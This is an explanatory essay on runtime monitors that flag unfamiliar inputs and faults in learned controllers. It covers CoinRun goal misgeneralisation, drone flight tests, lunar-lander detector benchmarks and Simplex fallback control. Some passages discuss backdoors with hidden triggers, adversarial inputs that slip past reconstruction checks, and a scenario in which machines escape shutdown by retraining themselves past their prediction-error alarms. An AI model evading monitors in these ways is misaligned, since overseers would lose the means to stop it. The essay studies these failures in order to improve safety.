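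The critic cited adversarial examples as evidence that networks group inputs differently from people. Adversarial examples are inputs altered slightly to make a network misjudge them, though a person would notice little or no difference. A classifier might label a photograph of a bus correctly but label the altered copy an ostrich.

Reconstruction error is poor at catching such changes. Suppose an image has 3,072 values between 0 and 1, and its usual squared error is 15. An attacker shifts every value by 2/255, or two steps on the usual scale of 256 brightness levels. If the rebuilt image stays the same and the shifts are unrelated to the existing errors, the squared error rises by about 0.19. This increase of about 1% would normally be too small to distinguish from the variation between images.

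Adversarial examples prove that the mismatch exists, but they come from a deliberate search against a particular network, so they do not show how often a kneeling worker in an ordinary factory would get a code that means sacks. The problem of the critic's new machine can arise without an attacker, and is probably the more realistic one for a robot.

### Christiano's claim about harmful competence

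The thread started with a more hopeful claim by Paul Christiano about malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something bad instead of blundering. The claim was about systems trained by gradient descent, which adjusts a network in small steps to improve its results on the training data.

The argument is that gradient descent can make part of a network competent only through what that part does during training. A part that is rarely or never active in training therefore cannot be intelligent. A malign failure requires intelligence, so it must use machinery that already runs on the training distribution, "just under different conditions that cause it to behave badly".

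King's conjecture that an agent loses its competence wherever it loses its alignment does not follow from this, because machinery that runs in training may also work well elsewhere. King noticed this gap and suggested that a network might have components that excel at specific tasks. A situation could then be new to the network as a whole but not to those components. For example, a soldier who changes sides uses the same skill at aiming against a different army.

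The commenter who thought that a network does much the same thing in deployment as in training had some hope, for that reason, that researchers could find dangerous machinery by studying a network's internals. They saw very little hope of finding an arbitrary backdoor before anyone had seen its trigger, the particular input that sets off the otherwise dormant behaviour.

However, the machinery can keep working while the goal changes. Training selects networks for how well they behave on the training data, and many goals can produce the same good behaviour there. Another commenter pointed to experiments on goal misgeneralisation, and participants in the thread then accepted that an agent can abandon its intended goal but keep its skills.

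If Christiano is right, a compressibility check may miss competent failures. The mechanisms behind such a failure developed on familiar inputs, so similar inputs are likely to activate them, and the detector is also most likely to accept those inputs. It is most likely to flag wildly unfamiliar inputs, on which the controller may be unable to act skilfully anyway.

### A coin in the wrong place

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the best-known experiment on goal misgeneralisation. The experiment uses CoinRun, a simple video game in which an agent jumps over walls and gaps and avoids enemies to reach a coin. The agent is trained by reinforcement learning, which means it tries actions and gradually favours those that earn more reward. During training, the coin is always at the right-hand end of the level.

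By the end of training, the agent collects the coin about 95% of the time. When the researchers put the coin somewhere else, the agent usually ignores it and heads for the right-hand wall, still clearing gaps and dodging enemies. Langosco and colleagues distinguish this from an ordinary loss of capability, in which the agent would fall into the gaps.

The agent could not have learned from its training data which goal was correct, because reaching the coin and reaching the wall always earned the same reward. It learned whichever goal its learning method happened to favour. More training on the same kind of level would not have provided evidence about which goal was correct.

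*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines the kind of shift that exposes such an error. A level is distinguishing if the true goal and the mistaken one (the proxy) call for different behaviour on it. Distinguishing levels make up a share *α* of training and a larger share *β* of deployment. The danger is greatest when *α* is near zero and *β* is near one.

Suppose *α* is 0.1% and *β* is 90%, and an agent that pursues the proxy fails on every distinguishing level. It fails on 1 level in 1,000 during testing and on 900 in 1,000 after deployment. Even a perfect detector would not help, because the distinguishing levels occurred in training, so they are in-distribution and the detector should accept them.

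In CoinRun, *α* is zero because the coin never moves in training, so a moved coin is something unfamiliar that a detector could find. In *Getting By Goal Misgeneralization With a Little Help From a Mentor*, Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) tested whether detectors would find it. They trained one agent on ordinary levels and another, the expert, on levels with the coin in random places. The first agent then played 1,000 levels with randomly placed coins. At each step, a detector decided whether that agent or the expert would choose the action. A run scored 10 if it reached the coin and 0 otherwise.

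A detector could do well just by calling the expert more often, so the researchers compared detectors that called the expert on the same share of steps. Five used the agent's uncertainty about its next action, such as a low probability for its preferred move. Two used Deep SVDD, a neural network that learns to place familiar inputs close together and scores a new input by its distance from them. One of these scored the game image, and the other scored the numbers in the agent's second-to-last layer. None of the detectors is a compressor, but the Deep SVDD versions score how unfamiliar an input is, as a compressibility check does.

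The agent scored higher with each of the seven detectors than it did without help. But the detectors based on uncertainty called the expert mostly at the right-hand wall, after the agent had passed the coin, and rarely when it met the coin. Deep SVDD did better than the uncertainty methods when it used the agent's internal numbers, but only slightly better when it used the image.

Trinh and colleagues then tried calling the expert at random, with a fixed probability at each step. This clearly beat the uncertainty methods and roughly equalled Deep SVDD. They also found no correlation between when the better version of Deep SVDD called the expert and when the misplaced coin appeared.

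The coin takes up very few pixels, which may explain why the image version did poorly. A check based on reconstruction error would have the same problem. Suppose a frame has 4,096 pixels with a typical error of 0.01 each, for a total of about 41. An autoencoder leaves out a misplaced coin that covers nine pixels, and the error on each of those pixels rises to 0.5. The total then rises by about 4.4, or 11%, and a slightly unusual background could easily add more than that.

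To test whether better decisions were possible, the researchers trained two more systems on the random levels themselves. The one using the image called the expert on 11.4% of steps when a coin was present and never when it was absent. The one using the agent's internal numbers called the expert on 6.1% of steps with a coin and 13.4% without one. It had learned to call near ledges, where the coin often lay.

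Both did far better than any of the detectors, but Trinh and colleagues concluded that the agent's internal numbers do not represent the coin at all. The agent had earned its reward without needing to notice the coin. This favours a separate autoencoder that works from the raw inputs, because it does not depend on what the controller has learned to ignore, although it still has to give enough weight to nine pixels.

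### Why a simple rule won

In *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, Plaut summarises a 2026 follow-up study led by Pavel Czempin. The main change was that the expert, once called, kept control until the end of the level. Two simple rules did best. One called the expert when the probability of the agent's preferred action fell below a threshold, and the other called the expert with a fixed probability at every step. Deep SVDD and an ensemble method did no better than choosing at random, at the start of each level, whether to call the expert.

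The rule with a fixed probability uses no information from the screen, but the longer a run lasts, the more likely it is that the rule has called the expert. With a probability of 1% per step, the expert has a 39% chance of having taken over by step 50 and an 87% chance by step 200. An agent that happens to run into the coin finishes early, while one that has missed it keeps playing, so the rule calls the expert mainly on runs that are going badly.

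Plaut points out that the rule succeeds only because the wrong goal in CoinRun is harmless. The agent loses nothing by standing at the wall until help arrives. If touching the wall killed the agent, most of the late calls would be useless. The agent's own uncertainty rises at the wall, and it probably did better in this study for the same reason, since the expert could now walk back to the coin.

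Plaut suggests that the more sophisticated detectors failed because a small yellow object in a new place is a subtler change than researchers usually study. Most tests of detectors compare whole collections of images, such as photographs of animals and photographs of house numbers, so high scores on them are little evidence of how well a detector will notice a change this subtle.

The difficulty extends beyond one game. *Learning to Coordinate with Experts* (Danesh, Trinh and colleagues, 2025) compared 23 methods for deciding when an expert should take control, some of them based on detecting unfamiliar inputs. The tests covered 19 environments, including mazes, video games and simulated robot tasks. No method was consistently best, and all of them fell far short of the best possible decisions.

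Danesh and colleagues also found a way to choose among methods without access to the deployment environment. They trained a deliberately weak agent on a few tasks, then ran both agents on the training tasks, with the fully trained agent as the expert. The weak agent's difficulties simulated those the real agent would have after deployment. A developer could use the same procedure to set a detector's threshold. It requires a rough idea of how badly the real agent will do in deployment, and Danesh and colleagues say that prediction would be impossible without some such knowledge.

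### Is unfamiliarity the right target?

A controller can handle some unfamiliar inputs well. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, repeated the CoinRun experiment but varied the coin's position within the rightmost 20% of the level during training. The resulting agent went for the coin wherever it was. A coin in the middle of the level is unfamiliar to both this agent and the original one, so a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs would interrupt both, even though only the original agent ignores the coin.

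*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin et al., 2023) argues that a safety monitor should therefore detect the model's errors rather than the novelty of its inputs. In the paper's experiments, monitors that scored very well at detecting novelty could give a false impression of safety, and ranking monitors by those scores did not identify the best ones for catching errors.

Suppose a system gets 5% of 900 familiar inputs wrong and 40% of 100 unfamiliar inputs wrong, for a total of 85 errors. A perfect novelty detector would reject all 100 unfamiliar inputs. That would prevent 40 errors and discard 60 correct answers, but the 45 errors on familiar inputs would remain.

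A compressibility check can let through those 45 errors and still do its job of keeping the system within its tested behaviour, because the error rate on accepted inputs is 5%, the same as in testing. Similarly, rejecting the flagged brain recordings in Bomatter and Gouk's work restored the classifier's usual accuracy but did not improve on it.

An error detector is meant to do more than flag unfamiliar inputs, but it has to learn from examples of the system's mistakes. Developers can collect these examples from familiar inputs, but not from inputs that have yet to arrive. The detector may itself be unreliable on unfamiliar inputs, so a check for unfamiliarity is still useful.

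Many detectors reuse a trained classifier and raise an alarm when its confidence is low or its internal features are unusual. Yucen Li and colleagues (2025) object to this practice in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. A classifier trained on cats and dogs has learned only what separates cats from dogs. It may confidently call an aeroplane a dog if the picture contains some of the features it uses to recognise dogs, and it may be unsure about an ambiguous animal even when the picture is like those it was trained on. The CoinRun agent's internal numbers, which omit the coin, have the same defect. Fitting a separate model to the inputs avoids this problem, although Li and colleagues argue that such models have fundamental limitations too.

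We can't always assume that a detector works as designed. *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (Fang et al., 2022) proves that in several settings, no method can get as close as desired to the best possible detector for every kind of unfamiliar data, however much familiar data it is given. One such setting is when familiar and unfamiliar data overlap.

When familiar and unfamiliar inputs overlap, a check can't learn the best rule from familiar data alone. For example, suppose familiar inputs are A or B with equal probability, and half of all live inputs are unfamiliar. If the unfamiliar inputs are all A, the best rule is to flag A, which is wrong 25% of the time. If they are all B, that same rule is wrong 75% of the time, and the best rule is to flag B. The familiar data are identical in both cases, so no amount of familiar data is enough to choose between the rules.

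Fang and colleagues also found conditions under which detection is learnable, and they argue that some practical problems meet them. These conditions restrict both the familiar and the unfamiliar data, so a developer who can describe the likely changes in advance is in a better position than one who wants protection against any possible change.

### Evidence from drone flights

Restricting a system to the conditions it was built for can help a great deal. *Runtime monitoring of operational design domain to safeguard machine learning components* (Torens, Jünger and colleagues, 2025) describes flight tests at the German Aerospace Center of a system meant for air taxis. A neural network searches pictures from a downward-facing camera for people on the landing site.

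The team defined an operational design domain for the network, based on its training data and on engineering judgement. The aircraft had to be between 20 and 50 metres above the ground, fly no faster than 10 metres per second and keep the camera within 10 degrees of vertical. It also had to stay within set boundaries on an airfield, which indirectly controlled what the camera could see. The task is harder over grass, trees, streets and cars than over plain concrete.

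In October 2022, the team flew a drone twelve times, with mannequins on the ground for all but the first flight, and recorded 6,993 images. On six of the flights, they deliberately broke the written limits, for example by flying at 80 metres or tilting the camera by 45 degrees. They then picked 587 images at random and marked the 684 mannequins in them by hand.

| | All labelled images | Images inside the operational design domain |
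|---|---|---|
| Precision (share of reported people that were real) | 0.74 | 0.96 |
| Recall (share of real people that the network found) | 0.51 | 0.87 |

Over all the labelled images, the network found about 349 mannequins, missed 335 and reported about 123 that did not exist. Both kinds of error were much less common inside the design domain. The improvement was this large partly because the team chose to fly half of the flights outside the domain's limits. On a route that rarely went outside those limits, the same filter would change the totals much less.

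The result supports the idea that a network works better under the conditions its developers prepared it for. It is less direct evidence that the network behaved *as tested*, because the comparison is between two sets of flight images, not between flights and an earlier test. Even in images that passed every limit, the network had a recall of 0.87, so it missed 13% of the mannequins.

The network can process up to 15 frames a second, so a hovering drone has more than one chance to detect the same person. But successive frames are nearly identical, so the chance of missing that person three times is probably much higher than the roughly 0.2% it would be if misses in different frames were independent.

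### A fault inside the written limits

On the last flight, the team put three layers of transparent tape over the lens to imitate a blurred camera. The drone flew at 40 metres and 5 metres per second with the camera pointing straight down. Altitude, speed and camera angle were all acceptable, so only a check on the images could reveal the fault.

Torens and colleagues check images with four statistics rather than an autoencoder. After interviewing experts, they chose brightness, colour saturation, entropy (here, the variety of grey levels) and the share of pixels on sharp edges. They fit a curve to each statistic's values in the training images and look for a cutoff beyond which there are too few training images to trust the network. They use the Mahalanobis distance to judge all four together.

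Brightness, saturation and entropy were much the same with and without the tape, but the share of edge pixels was at most 0.01 in the blurred images and at least 0.1 in the others. Any cutoff between those values would separate the two groups completely. By contrast, the variational autoencoder that Yamaç and colleagues trained on sharp photographs rebuilt blurred ones more accurately than sharp ones.

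One well-chosen statistic can therefore detect a fault that a general measure of compressibility misses. But the team knew which fault it would simulate, and three of the four statistics would have missed it. A different fault, such as a lens that distorts shapes but keeps edges sharp, might leave all four unchanged.

The monitor marked results as trustworthy or not on a video stream for an operator on the ground. It was not connected to the autopilot, so the flights tested the filtering of results but not a change of control. Torens and colleagues note that a cutoff that rejects more images should improve the network's results, but there will be no results to use for more of the time.

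### What the European guidance asks for

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's guidance on machine learning in aircraft, updated in 2024, distinguishes the operating conditions for the whole system from those for the machine-learning component, according to Torens and colleagues. On the test flights, the aircraft could operate at up to 100 metres and 15 metres per second, while the network's limits were 50 metres and 10 metres per second. An aircraft can therefore be within its limits while one of its components is outside its own.

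The agency's definition of an operational design domain includes the minimum and maximum of each condition, its distribution within that range, and how its limits may depend on other conditions. For instance, when a drone flies at 10 metres per second, the ground crosses its camera's view two and a half times as fast from 20 metres up as from 50 metres. A sensible speed limit might therefore be lower near the ground, but the drone team's separate limits on speed and height allowed every combination of the two within their ranges.

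In its guidance, the agency asks designers to build in monitoring of whether inputs stay within the specified limits, "both in terms of input parameter range and distribution". It lists detecting out-of-distribution inputs as a separate requirement. It also sets separate objectives for monitoring the component's outputs and its confidence, so it does not treat familiar inputs as sufficient proof of correct results. Designers must also warn the user about unsafe conditions early enough for the user to act.

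Anyone can read a written limit of 50 metres, argue about it and check it with a sensor independent of the camera. The drone's altitude monitor used satellite positioning and a terrain map, so tape on the lens could not affect it. But a written limit covers only the conditions that someone thought to list, while a learned test of familiarity can respond to others. It is much harder to say in advance what a learned test will accept.

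Neither shows that the component has learned the right response to everything it accepts. The European traffic sign that a network failed to learn, despite having pictures of it, could pass both. Testing has to reveal such gaps.

As a system's permitted conditions widen, its written limits exclude fewer situations. Hodge and colleagues note that at the highest level of automation, a vehicle must be able to operate anywhere, so its design domain is the whole real world. Written limits then exclude nothing, and only a test of what the model has learned can trigger a handover of control.

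## How well does the check work on a system that acts over time?

The drone team's image monitor scored each picture separately. But a robot acts on what it sees, and its actions affect what it sees next. A small mistake can put it in a slightly unusual position, where a larger mistake is more likely.

Some faults show up only in the sequence of frames. Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Foresight*, give the example of an object resting on a table. This is normal before a robot grasps the object and after it puts the object down, but if the robot has just tried to lift the object, the grasp has failed. The image may be the same in all three cases, so a score based on the image alone can't detect the failure.

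Timing matters as well, because a late alarm may be useless, and the AUROC ignores when alarms come.

### Predicting the next frame

In *Is there a ML agent that abandons it's utility function out-of-distribution*, the commenter who proposed the compressibility check answered the critic by proposing a second test. At each step, the machine predicts its next few frames, allowing for the effects of its own actions. A separate process compares these predictions with what the sensors report and adds up the errors. If the total is several times its usual value in simulation, the machine shuts down.

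A machine can't predict the result of a coin toss, so the commenter wanted its predictions to give a probability for each of heads, tails and landing on edge. A self-driving car could predict a three-dimensional map of its surroundings that gives the probability of a collision in each cell.

This is still a compressibility check, but it applies to the sequence instead of a single frame. If the predictor gives the next frame the probability *p*(*x*ₜ₊₁ | *x*ₜ, *a*ₜ), where *x*ₜ is the current frame and *a*ₜ is the action, then −log₂ of that probability is the next frame's code length given *x*ₜ and *a*ₜ.

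Suppose a cart's position ranged from 0 to 10 metres in training, and one command moves it forward by 0.5 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1. The cart is at 4 metres when it receives the command, but a wheel jams and it stays there. That position is well within the training range, so an autoencoder that sees only positions is unlikely to flag it. The predictor's estimate was 4.5 metres, so its error is five standard deviations, which adds about 18 bits to the code length.

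The second test could also catch the critic's new press, which looks like the old ones but changes its cycle in response to the robot's arm. The predictor has learned a fixed cycle, so its error rises when the press deviates from it, but the arm may already be inside the press by then.

The test is less promising against goal misgeneralisation. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin moved through the level much as it had in training. A predictor that knows the agent's actions might forecast its frames accurately even while the agent pursues the wrong goal.

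### Adding up the errors

The commenter wasn't sure how to add up the errors in a robust way. A plain total keeps growing even when nothing is wrong, so it eventually crosses any fixed threshold. The statistician E. S. Page introduced a standard remedy in 1954, the cumulative sum. Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, give one version as

*g*ₜ = max(0, *g*ₜ₋₁ + *e*ₜ − *ν* − *k*)

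Here *e*ₜ is the error at step *t*, *ν* is the average error in normal operation, and *k* is a small allowance for ordinary variation. The detector raises an alarm when *g* exceeds a threshold. Because *g* cannot fall below zero, a long period of low error does not build up a negative total that could hide a later fault.

Suppose *ν* = 1, *k* = 0.5 and the threshold is 3.5. The machine has one harmless jolt at step 3, and a real fault begins at step 6.

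| Step | Error | Error − 1.5 | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | −0.3 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0 |
| 3 | 3.0 | +1.5 | 1.5 |
| 4 | 0.9 | −0.6 | 0.9 |
| 5 | 1.1 | −0.4 | 0.5 |
| 6 | 2.3 | +0.8 | 1.3 |
| 7 | 2.5 | +1.0 | 2.3 |
| 8 | 2.2 | +0.7 | 3.0 |
| 9 | 2.6 | +1.1 | 4.1 |

The alarm comes at step 9. Any threshold on single errors low enough to detect the fault would also have triggered an alarm at the jolt, because the jolt produced a larger error than any step of the fault.

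The check detects a fault after a delay, which is longer for smaller faults. A fault that raises the average error by 1.4 adds 0.9 to the sum at each step and reaches the threshold in about four steps. One that raises it by 0.6 adds only 0.1 and takes about 35. If the increase is smaller than *k*, the sum tends to fall back to zero and may never reach the threshold.

### Retraining on flagged cases

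The commenter also suggested adding cases with high prediction error to both the training environment and the predictor's own data, so that the machine can handle them next time. Adding them only to the predictor's data would stop the alarms without making the controller any better at handling those cases.

The commenter wanted humans to authorise each update. Otherwise, in the commenter's scenario, a machine could leave the factory and freeze when its prediction error rose. The system would automatically add the outside world to its simulation, train on it and unfreeze the machine, which would carry on until its prediction error rose again. The machines could escape by repeating this cycle.

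Human approval reduces this risk, but small approvals can add up. Suppose a detector accepts speeds up to 10% above the fastest in its training data, and each update adds runs just beyond that limit. After seven updates the limit has nearly doubled, although each reviewer approved an increase of only about 10%. The original tests do not cover the added range, so engineers would have to retest the system before claiming that it stays within its tested behaviour.

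Researchers have built systems that retrain without this kind of approval. *Run-Time Monitoring of Machine Learning for Robotic Perception* (Rahman, Corke and Dayoub, 2021) describes a robot whose pedestrian detector learned from its own false detections. Automatic filters picked these out, so nobody had to label the images by hand, and retraining on them improved the detector's performance the next time the robot passed through the same place. But if a filter mistook a real pedestrian for a false detection, retraining would teach the detector to miss people.

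A monitor that stores recent frames can have a similar problem within a single run, because an obstacle that stays in view long enough starts to look normal. *PATCH* (Zhou, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor for robot arms that avoids this. When part of the image differs from the prediction and the robot's own movement does not explain the difference, the monitor stores the predicted content for that part instead of the camera's image.

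### Eight detectors on a lunar lander

OOD-RL-Bench, which Mittag and colleagues released in July 2026, tests detectors on a simulated lunar lander. Eight numbers describe the lander's state, including its position, speed and tilt, and a trained agent chooses which of three engines to fire, if any. The researchers fitted eight detectors to 30 normal flights, then tested them on nine kinds of fault, with 20 flights for each. A flight lasted up to 500 steps and the fault began about a third of the way through, which left at most 334 steps to detect it.

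Detector scores can drift during a flight even when nothing is wrong. One detector, which measures how quickly similar trajectories separate, told late steps from early ones in fault-free flights with an AUROC of 0.812. When the researchers removed this effect by comparing each step after the fault began with the same step of a matching fault-free flight, that detector's average AUROC fell from 0.901 to 0.539.

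The table gives each detector's average over the nine faults. If a detector raised no alarm after the fault began, the researchers counted its delay as 334 steps.

| Detector | What it scores | AUROC | False-positive rate at 95% detection | Delay (steps) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamics model | Error in predicting the next state | 0.874 | 0.378 | 271.9 |
| Time-series features | Unusual patterns over a recent window | 0.839 | 0.384 | 49.2 |
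| Kernel density | Scarcity of similar training states | 0.730 | 0.609 | 163.1 |
| Ensemble disagreement | Disagreement among several predictors | 0.720 | 0.642 | 131.6 |
| Autoencoder | Reconstruction error | 0.705 | 0.668 | 130.3 |
| Mahalanobis distance | Distance from the average training state | 0.649 | 0.743 | 108.9 |
| Lyapunov divergence | Speed at which similar trajectories separate | 0.539 | 0.742 | 261.6 |
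| Cumulative sum | Accumulated deviation from normal | 0.495 | 0.806 | 145.5 |

The autoencoder was not the best detector for any of the nine faults. To catch 95% of faulty steps, it would also have to flag about two-thirds of normal ones.

The dynamics model is close to the forum's second test, although it does not add up its errors. It predicts the next state from the current state and the action. To allow for chance, it draws many possible next states. The score is the distance from the actual next state to the nearest of these. In the coin example, it would draw both heads and tails, so either result would get a low score.

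How well the detectors did depended heavily on the fault:

| Fault | Best detector by AUROC | AUROC | Its delay (steps) | Shortest delay of any detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random noise in all readings | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Readings that drop to zero | Time-series features | 0.998 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Readings shuffled in time | Time-series features | 0.999 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
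| Sudden shift in all readings | Kernel density | 0.997 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Readings that arrive late | Dynamics model | 0.697 | 322.8 | 72.6 |
| Engine command that sticks | Kernel density | 0.919 | 45.3 | 32.1 |
| Movements that are too large | Dynamics model | 0.927 | 297.3 | 26.9 |
| Movements too large only when the main engine fires | Dynamics model | 0.636 | 334.0 | 145.9 |
| Movements that gradually become too large | Dynamics model | 0.869 | 326.1 | 81.3 |

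The first four faults distort the readings so much that the best detectors detect them almost at once. Late readings are harder to detect because each one is a real state from a few steps earlier. A system's own actions can also expose a fault. When the engine command is stuck, the wrong thrust soon carries the lander into unusual states, which the kernel density detector detects even though it does not receive the command as input.

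The fault tied to the main engine was the hardest to detect. The dynamics model had the highest AUROC on it, at only 0.636, and raised no alarm in any of the 20 flights. The cumulative sum had the shortest delay, but its AUROC was 0.470, worse than guessing. Its early alarms were probably not a response to the fault. A detector that fires at random on 1% of steps raises its first alarm after about 100 steps on average, whether or not there is a fault.

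### Why a good ranker can raise late alarms

The dynamics model had the best average AUROC and the longest average delay. Unlike the AUROC, the delay depends on the threshold. Mittag and colleagues set this model's threshold at the highest score in a set of held-back normal data, but for most of the other detectors they used a high percentile of the normal scores.

Suppose 99 normal steps score between 1 and 3, one rough landing scores 10, and every faulty step scores 5 or 6. The AUROC is 0.99. The detector never raises an alarm if the threshold is 10. If the threshold is 4, it raises an alarm on the first faulty step, but it also stops the machine on every rough landing.

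The benchmark covers one agent on one simple simulated machine, and its averages depend on how severe the researchers made each fault. The dynamics model had an AUROC of 0.927 when they made the lander's movements 2.2 times too large, but only 0.608 when the movements were 1.15 times too large. The results show which kinds of fault each detector tends to miss, but the error rates would not apply to a factory robot with cameras.

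The same researchers published a broader test in November, *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026). They compared 15 detectors in six simulated environments, including the lander, three walking or running robots and a simple video game, and trained ten agents for each environment. This time nearly all the thresholds followed one rule, which allowed false alarms on about 5% of normal steps.

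The dynamics model's average delay was now 12.5 steps, with an AUROC of 0.917. The autoencoder's was 30.7 steps, with an AUROC of 0.861. The lower threshold probably explains much of the improvement, but the main comparison also used only four faults and left out the two hardest from the first benchmark. At this threshold, random alarms on 5% of steps would give an average delay of 20 steps, so the autoencoder's 30.7 is not good evidence of early detection.

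The new detector in this test, ACTI, had the highest AUROC, 0.958, and a delay of 11.1 steps. It uses two models, one that predicts the next state and one that works backwards to the previous state. Mittag and colleagues recommend a simpler version with only the forward model, because its AUROC was not significantly different and it raised alarms about two steps sooner. The simpler version scores each step by the negative log-likelihood of the next state given the current state and the action, which is a code length. It compares the score with the usual value at that point in the run and averages the result over the last 20 steps. This method is very close to what the forum commenter proposed.

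For medium-strength faults, averaging ACTI's score over 20 steps instead of scoring single steps raised its AUROC from 0.929 to 0.969 but increased the delay from 2.2 to 6.2 steps.

In a test outside the main comparison, the researchers made the movements of a simulated two-link arm too large. The autoencoder scored 0.539 and ACTI about 0.96, so most of the evidence of the fault was in how one state followed another. When the lander's readings arrived late, the autoencoder scored 0.507 and ACTI only about 0.68. The researchers could not properly test late readings or action-dependent faults in four of the six environments, because they could not control the strength of those faults.

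Cumulative sums did badly here too. One that added up deviations in the state took 182.5 steps to raise an alarm. But neither benchmark has results for a cumulative sum of the dynamics model's prediction errors, so the forum commenter's exact combination is untested there.

### False alarms over a working shift

At ten frames a second, the benchmark's false-alarm rate of 5% would mean 14,400 false alarms in an eight-hour shift. A 1% rate would mean 2,880, and limiting them to one per shift would require a rate of about 3.5 per million frames.

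One remedy is to stop the machine only after several alarms in a row. If each normal frame had an independent 1% chance of an alarm, three in a row would occur about 0.3 times per shift, and the third alarm would come only 0.2 seconds after the first.

But neighbouring frames are not independent, so glare from a window that sets off one alarm will probably set off the next. Suppose 1% of normal frames still raise an alarm, but each alarm has a 90% chance of being followed by another. The 2,880 alarms now come in about 288 runs with an average length of ten frames. About 233 of these runs last at least three frames, so the rule would cause that many false stops per shift. To reduce that to one, the machine would have to wait for 55 alarms in a row, which takes about five and a half seconds.

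The rule also delays real alarms. If a detector catches half of all faulty frames, independently of each other, it takes two frames on average to raise its first alarm but 14 to raise three in a row. A cumulative sum or a moving average is less affected by a missed frame because it doesn't start again from zero, but lasting glare can cause errors in these methods too.

### Failure detection for learned robot controllers

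Tests on robot arms give similar results. In *Foundational World Models Accurately Detect Bimanual Manipulator Failures*, Ward, Ho and colleagues (2026) used recordings of a two-armed robot plugging in cables in a data centre, where the usual failure was a dropped cable. They trained a model on normal runs to predict the next camera images and joint readings from recent ones and the robot's commands.

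The model's prediction error detected 87.5% of the failed runs, and its uncertainty estimate detected 95.1%. An ordinary autoencoder's reconstruction error detected only 45.8% and raised more false alarms. The test set had just nine failed runs and seven normal ones, so the model's two scores differ by less than one run, and both exceed the autoencoder's by about four. A remote technician was steering the robot, so these results do not show how the method would work with a learned controller.

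Zhang and colleagues tested Foresight, a detector built on a model that predicts the effects of actions, on real robots with learned controllers. A classifier that judged each step separately had an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.59. A version that used the whole sequence so far scored between 0.87 and 0.93 in three of the four robot and controller combinations, and 0.76 on simulated household tasks averaging more than 8,000 steps. A compressibility check has the advantage of needing only normal data, whereas Foresight learns from both successful and failed runs.

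A learned controller can cope with some unfamiliar inputs, so *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) combines a novelty score with a measure of how uncertain the controller is about its next actions. On five tasks, two of them with real robots, raising an alarm when either signal triggered caught every failure but also stopped about 95% of successful runs. Requiring both signals caught 91% of failures and stopped 35% of successful runs.

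Römer and colleagues also tried different ways of combining scores over time. Using only the latest score flagged most successful runs as failures. Adding up all the scores since the start of the run detected failures late, largely because failed runs last longer and so reach higher totals. Adding up the scores in a short recent window gave earlier warnings than the full sum and far fewer false alarms than the latest score alone.

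In many tasks, scores rise at predictable moments, such as when a robot grasps an object. *SAFECAST* (2026) notes that recent methods for detecting robot failures therefore use thresholds that vary over time. Developers usually calibrate these thresholds on whole successful runs, which avoids treating neighbouring frames as independent but leaves much less data. Ward and colleagues had seven normal runs for calibration. By the ranking argument for held-out frames, seven runs cannot guarantee a false-alarm rate below one in eight per run, and guaranteeing a 1% rate would take at least 99 runs.

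A monitor can avoid many false alarms by using the robot's planned motion. The PATCH monitor raises an alarm only when an unexpected change persists along the arm's planned path. When a hand or towel briefly entered the work area, PATCH raised a false alarm in 7% of cases, compared with 97% for a monitor that reacted to any visual change. It still caught 97% of the obstacles that stayed in the way. The method relies on fixed, carefully calibrated cameras, so it would be harder to use on a moving robot.

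Zhou and colleagues also tested a general-purpose vision-language model as the monitor. It gave the correct signal in 17 of 20 trials with real robots, compared with 18 for PATCH. But it took about 2.85 seconds per frame, compared with 0.018 for PATCH, and its warning could arrive after the arm had touched the obstacle.

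## Can a conventional controller take over safely?

An early alarm is useful only if the fallback controller can still keep the machine safe when it takes over. Control engineers worked on this problem long before autoencoders were used to raise the alarm. Their standard answer is the Simplex architecture, which combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a switch between them. In *ASTM F3269*, Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues trace the name to work by Seto and colleagues in 1998. In 2001 Lui Sha summed up the idea as using "simplicity to control complexity". Run-time assurance is the broader term for any design in which a trusted mechanism checks an untrusted controller during operation and overrides it when necessary.

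Some fighter aircraft already carry one such system. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes an incident in May 2016 in which a student pilot passed out during a turn at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The F-16 dropped from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

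The untrusted controller in this case was the pilot. The system had to detect that the aircraft was about to hit the ground, but didn't have to determine why the pilot had stopped flying it. The same approach suits neural networks, because engineers can verify the switch and the fallback controller once and then retrain the network without repeating that work.

### The recoverable set

The switch has to act while the fallback controller can still prevent harm. Hobbs and colleagues therefore distinguish two sets of states. The constraint set contains every state that breaks no safety rule at that moment. The recoverable set, which they call the safe set, contains only the states from which the fallback controller will go on obeying every rule:

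*S* = {*x* : *φ*(*t*; *x*) ∈ *C* for all *t* ≥ 0}

Here *C* is the constraint set, and *φ*(*t*; *x*) is the state the machine reaches if it starts at *x* and the fallback controller runs for time *t*. A car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour is in the constraint set, because it has not hit anything yet, but it is not in the recoverable set.

If the fallback is to brake in a straight line, the recoverable set has a simple formula. A vehicle with speed *v*, braking deceleration *a* and a delay *r* before the brakes act needs a distance of

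*vr* + *v*²/(2*a*)

to stop. At 15 m/s, with braking of 5 m/s² and a half-second delay, this is 7.5 + 22.5 = 30 metres. The vehicle can recover if the nearest obstacle is at least that far away.

Each further second of detection delay adds 15 metres to the stopping distance. If the obstacle is 30 metres away and the alarm comes one second late, the vehicle has 7.5 metres left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at about 12 m/s (44 km/h).

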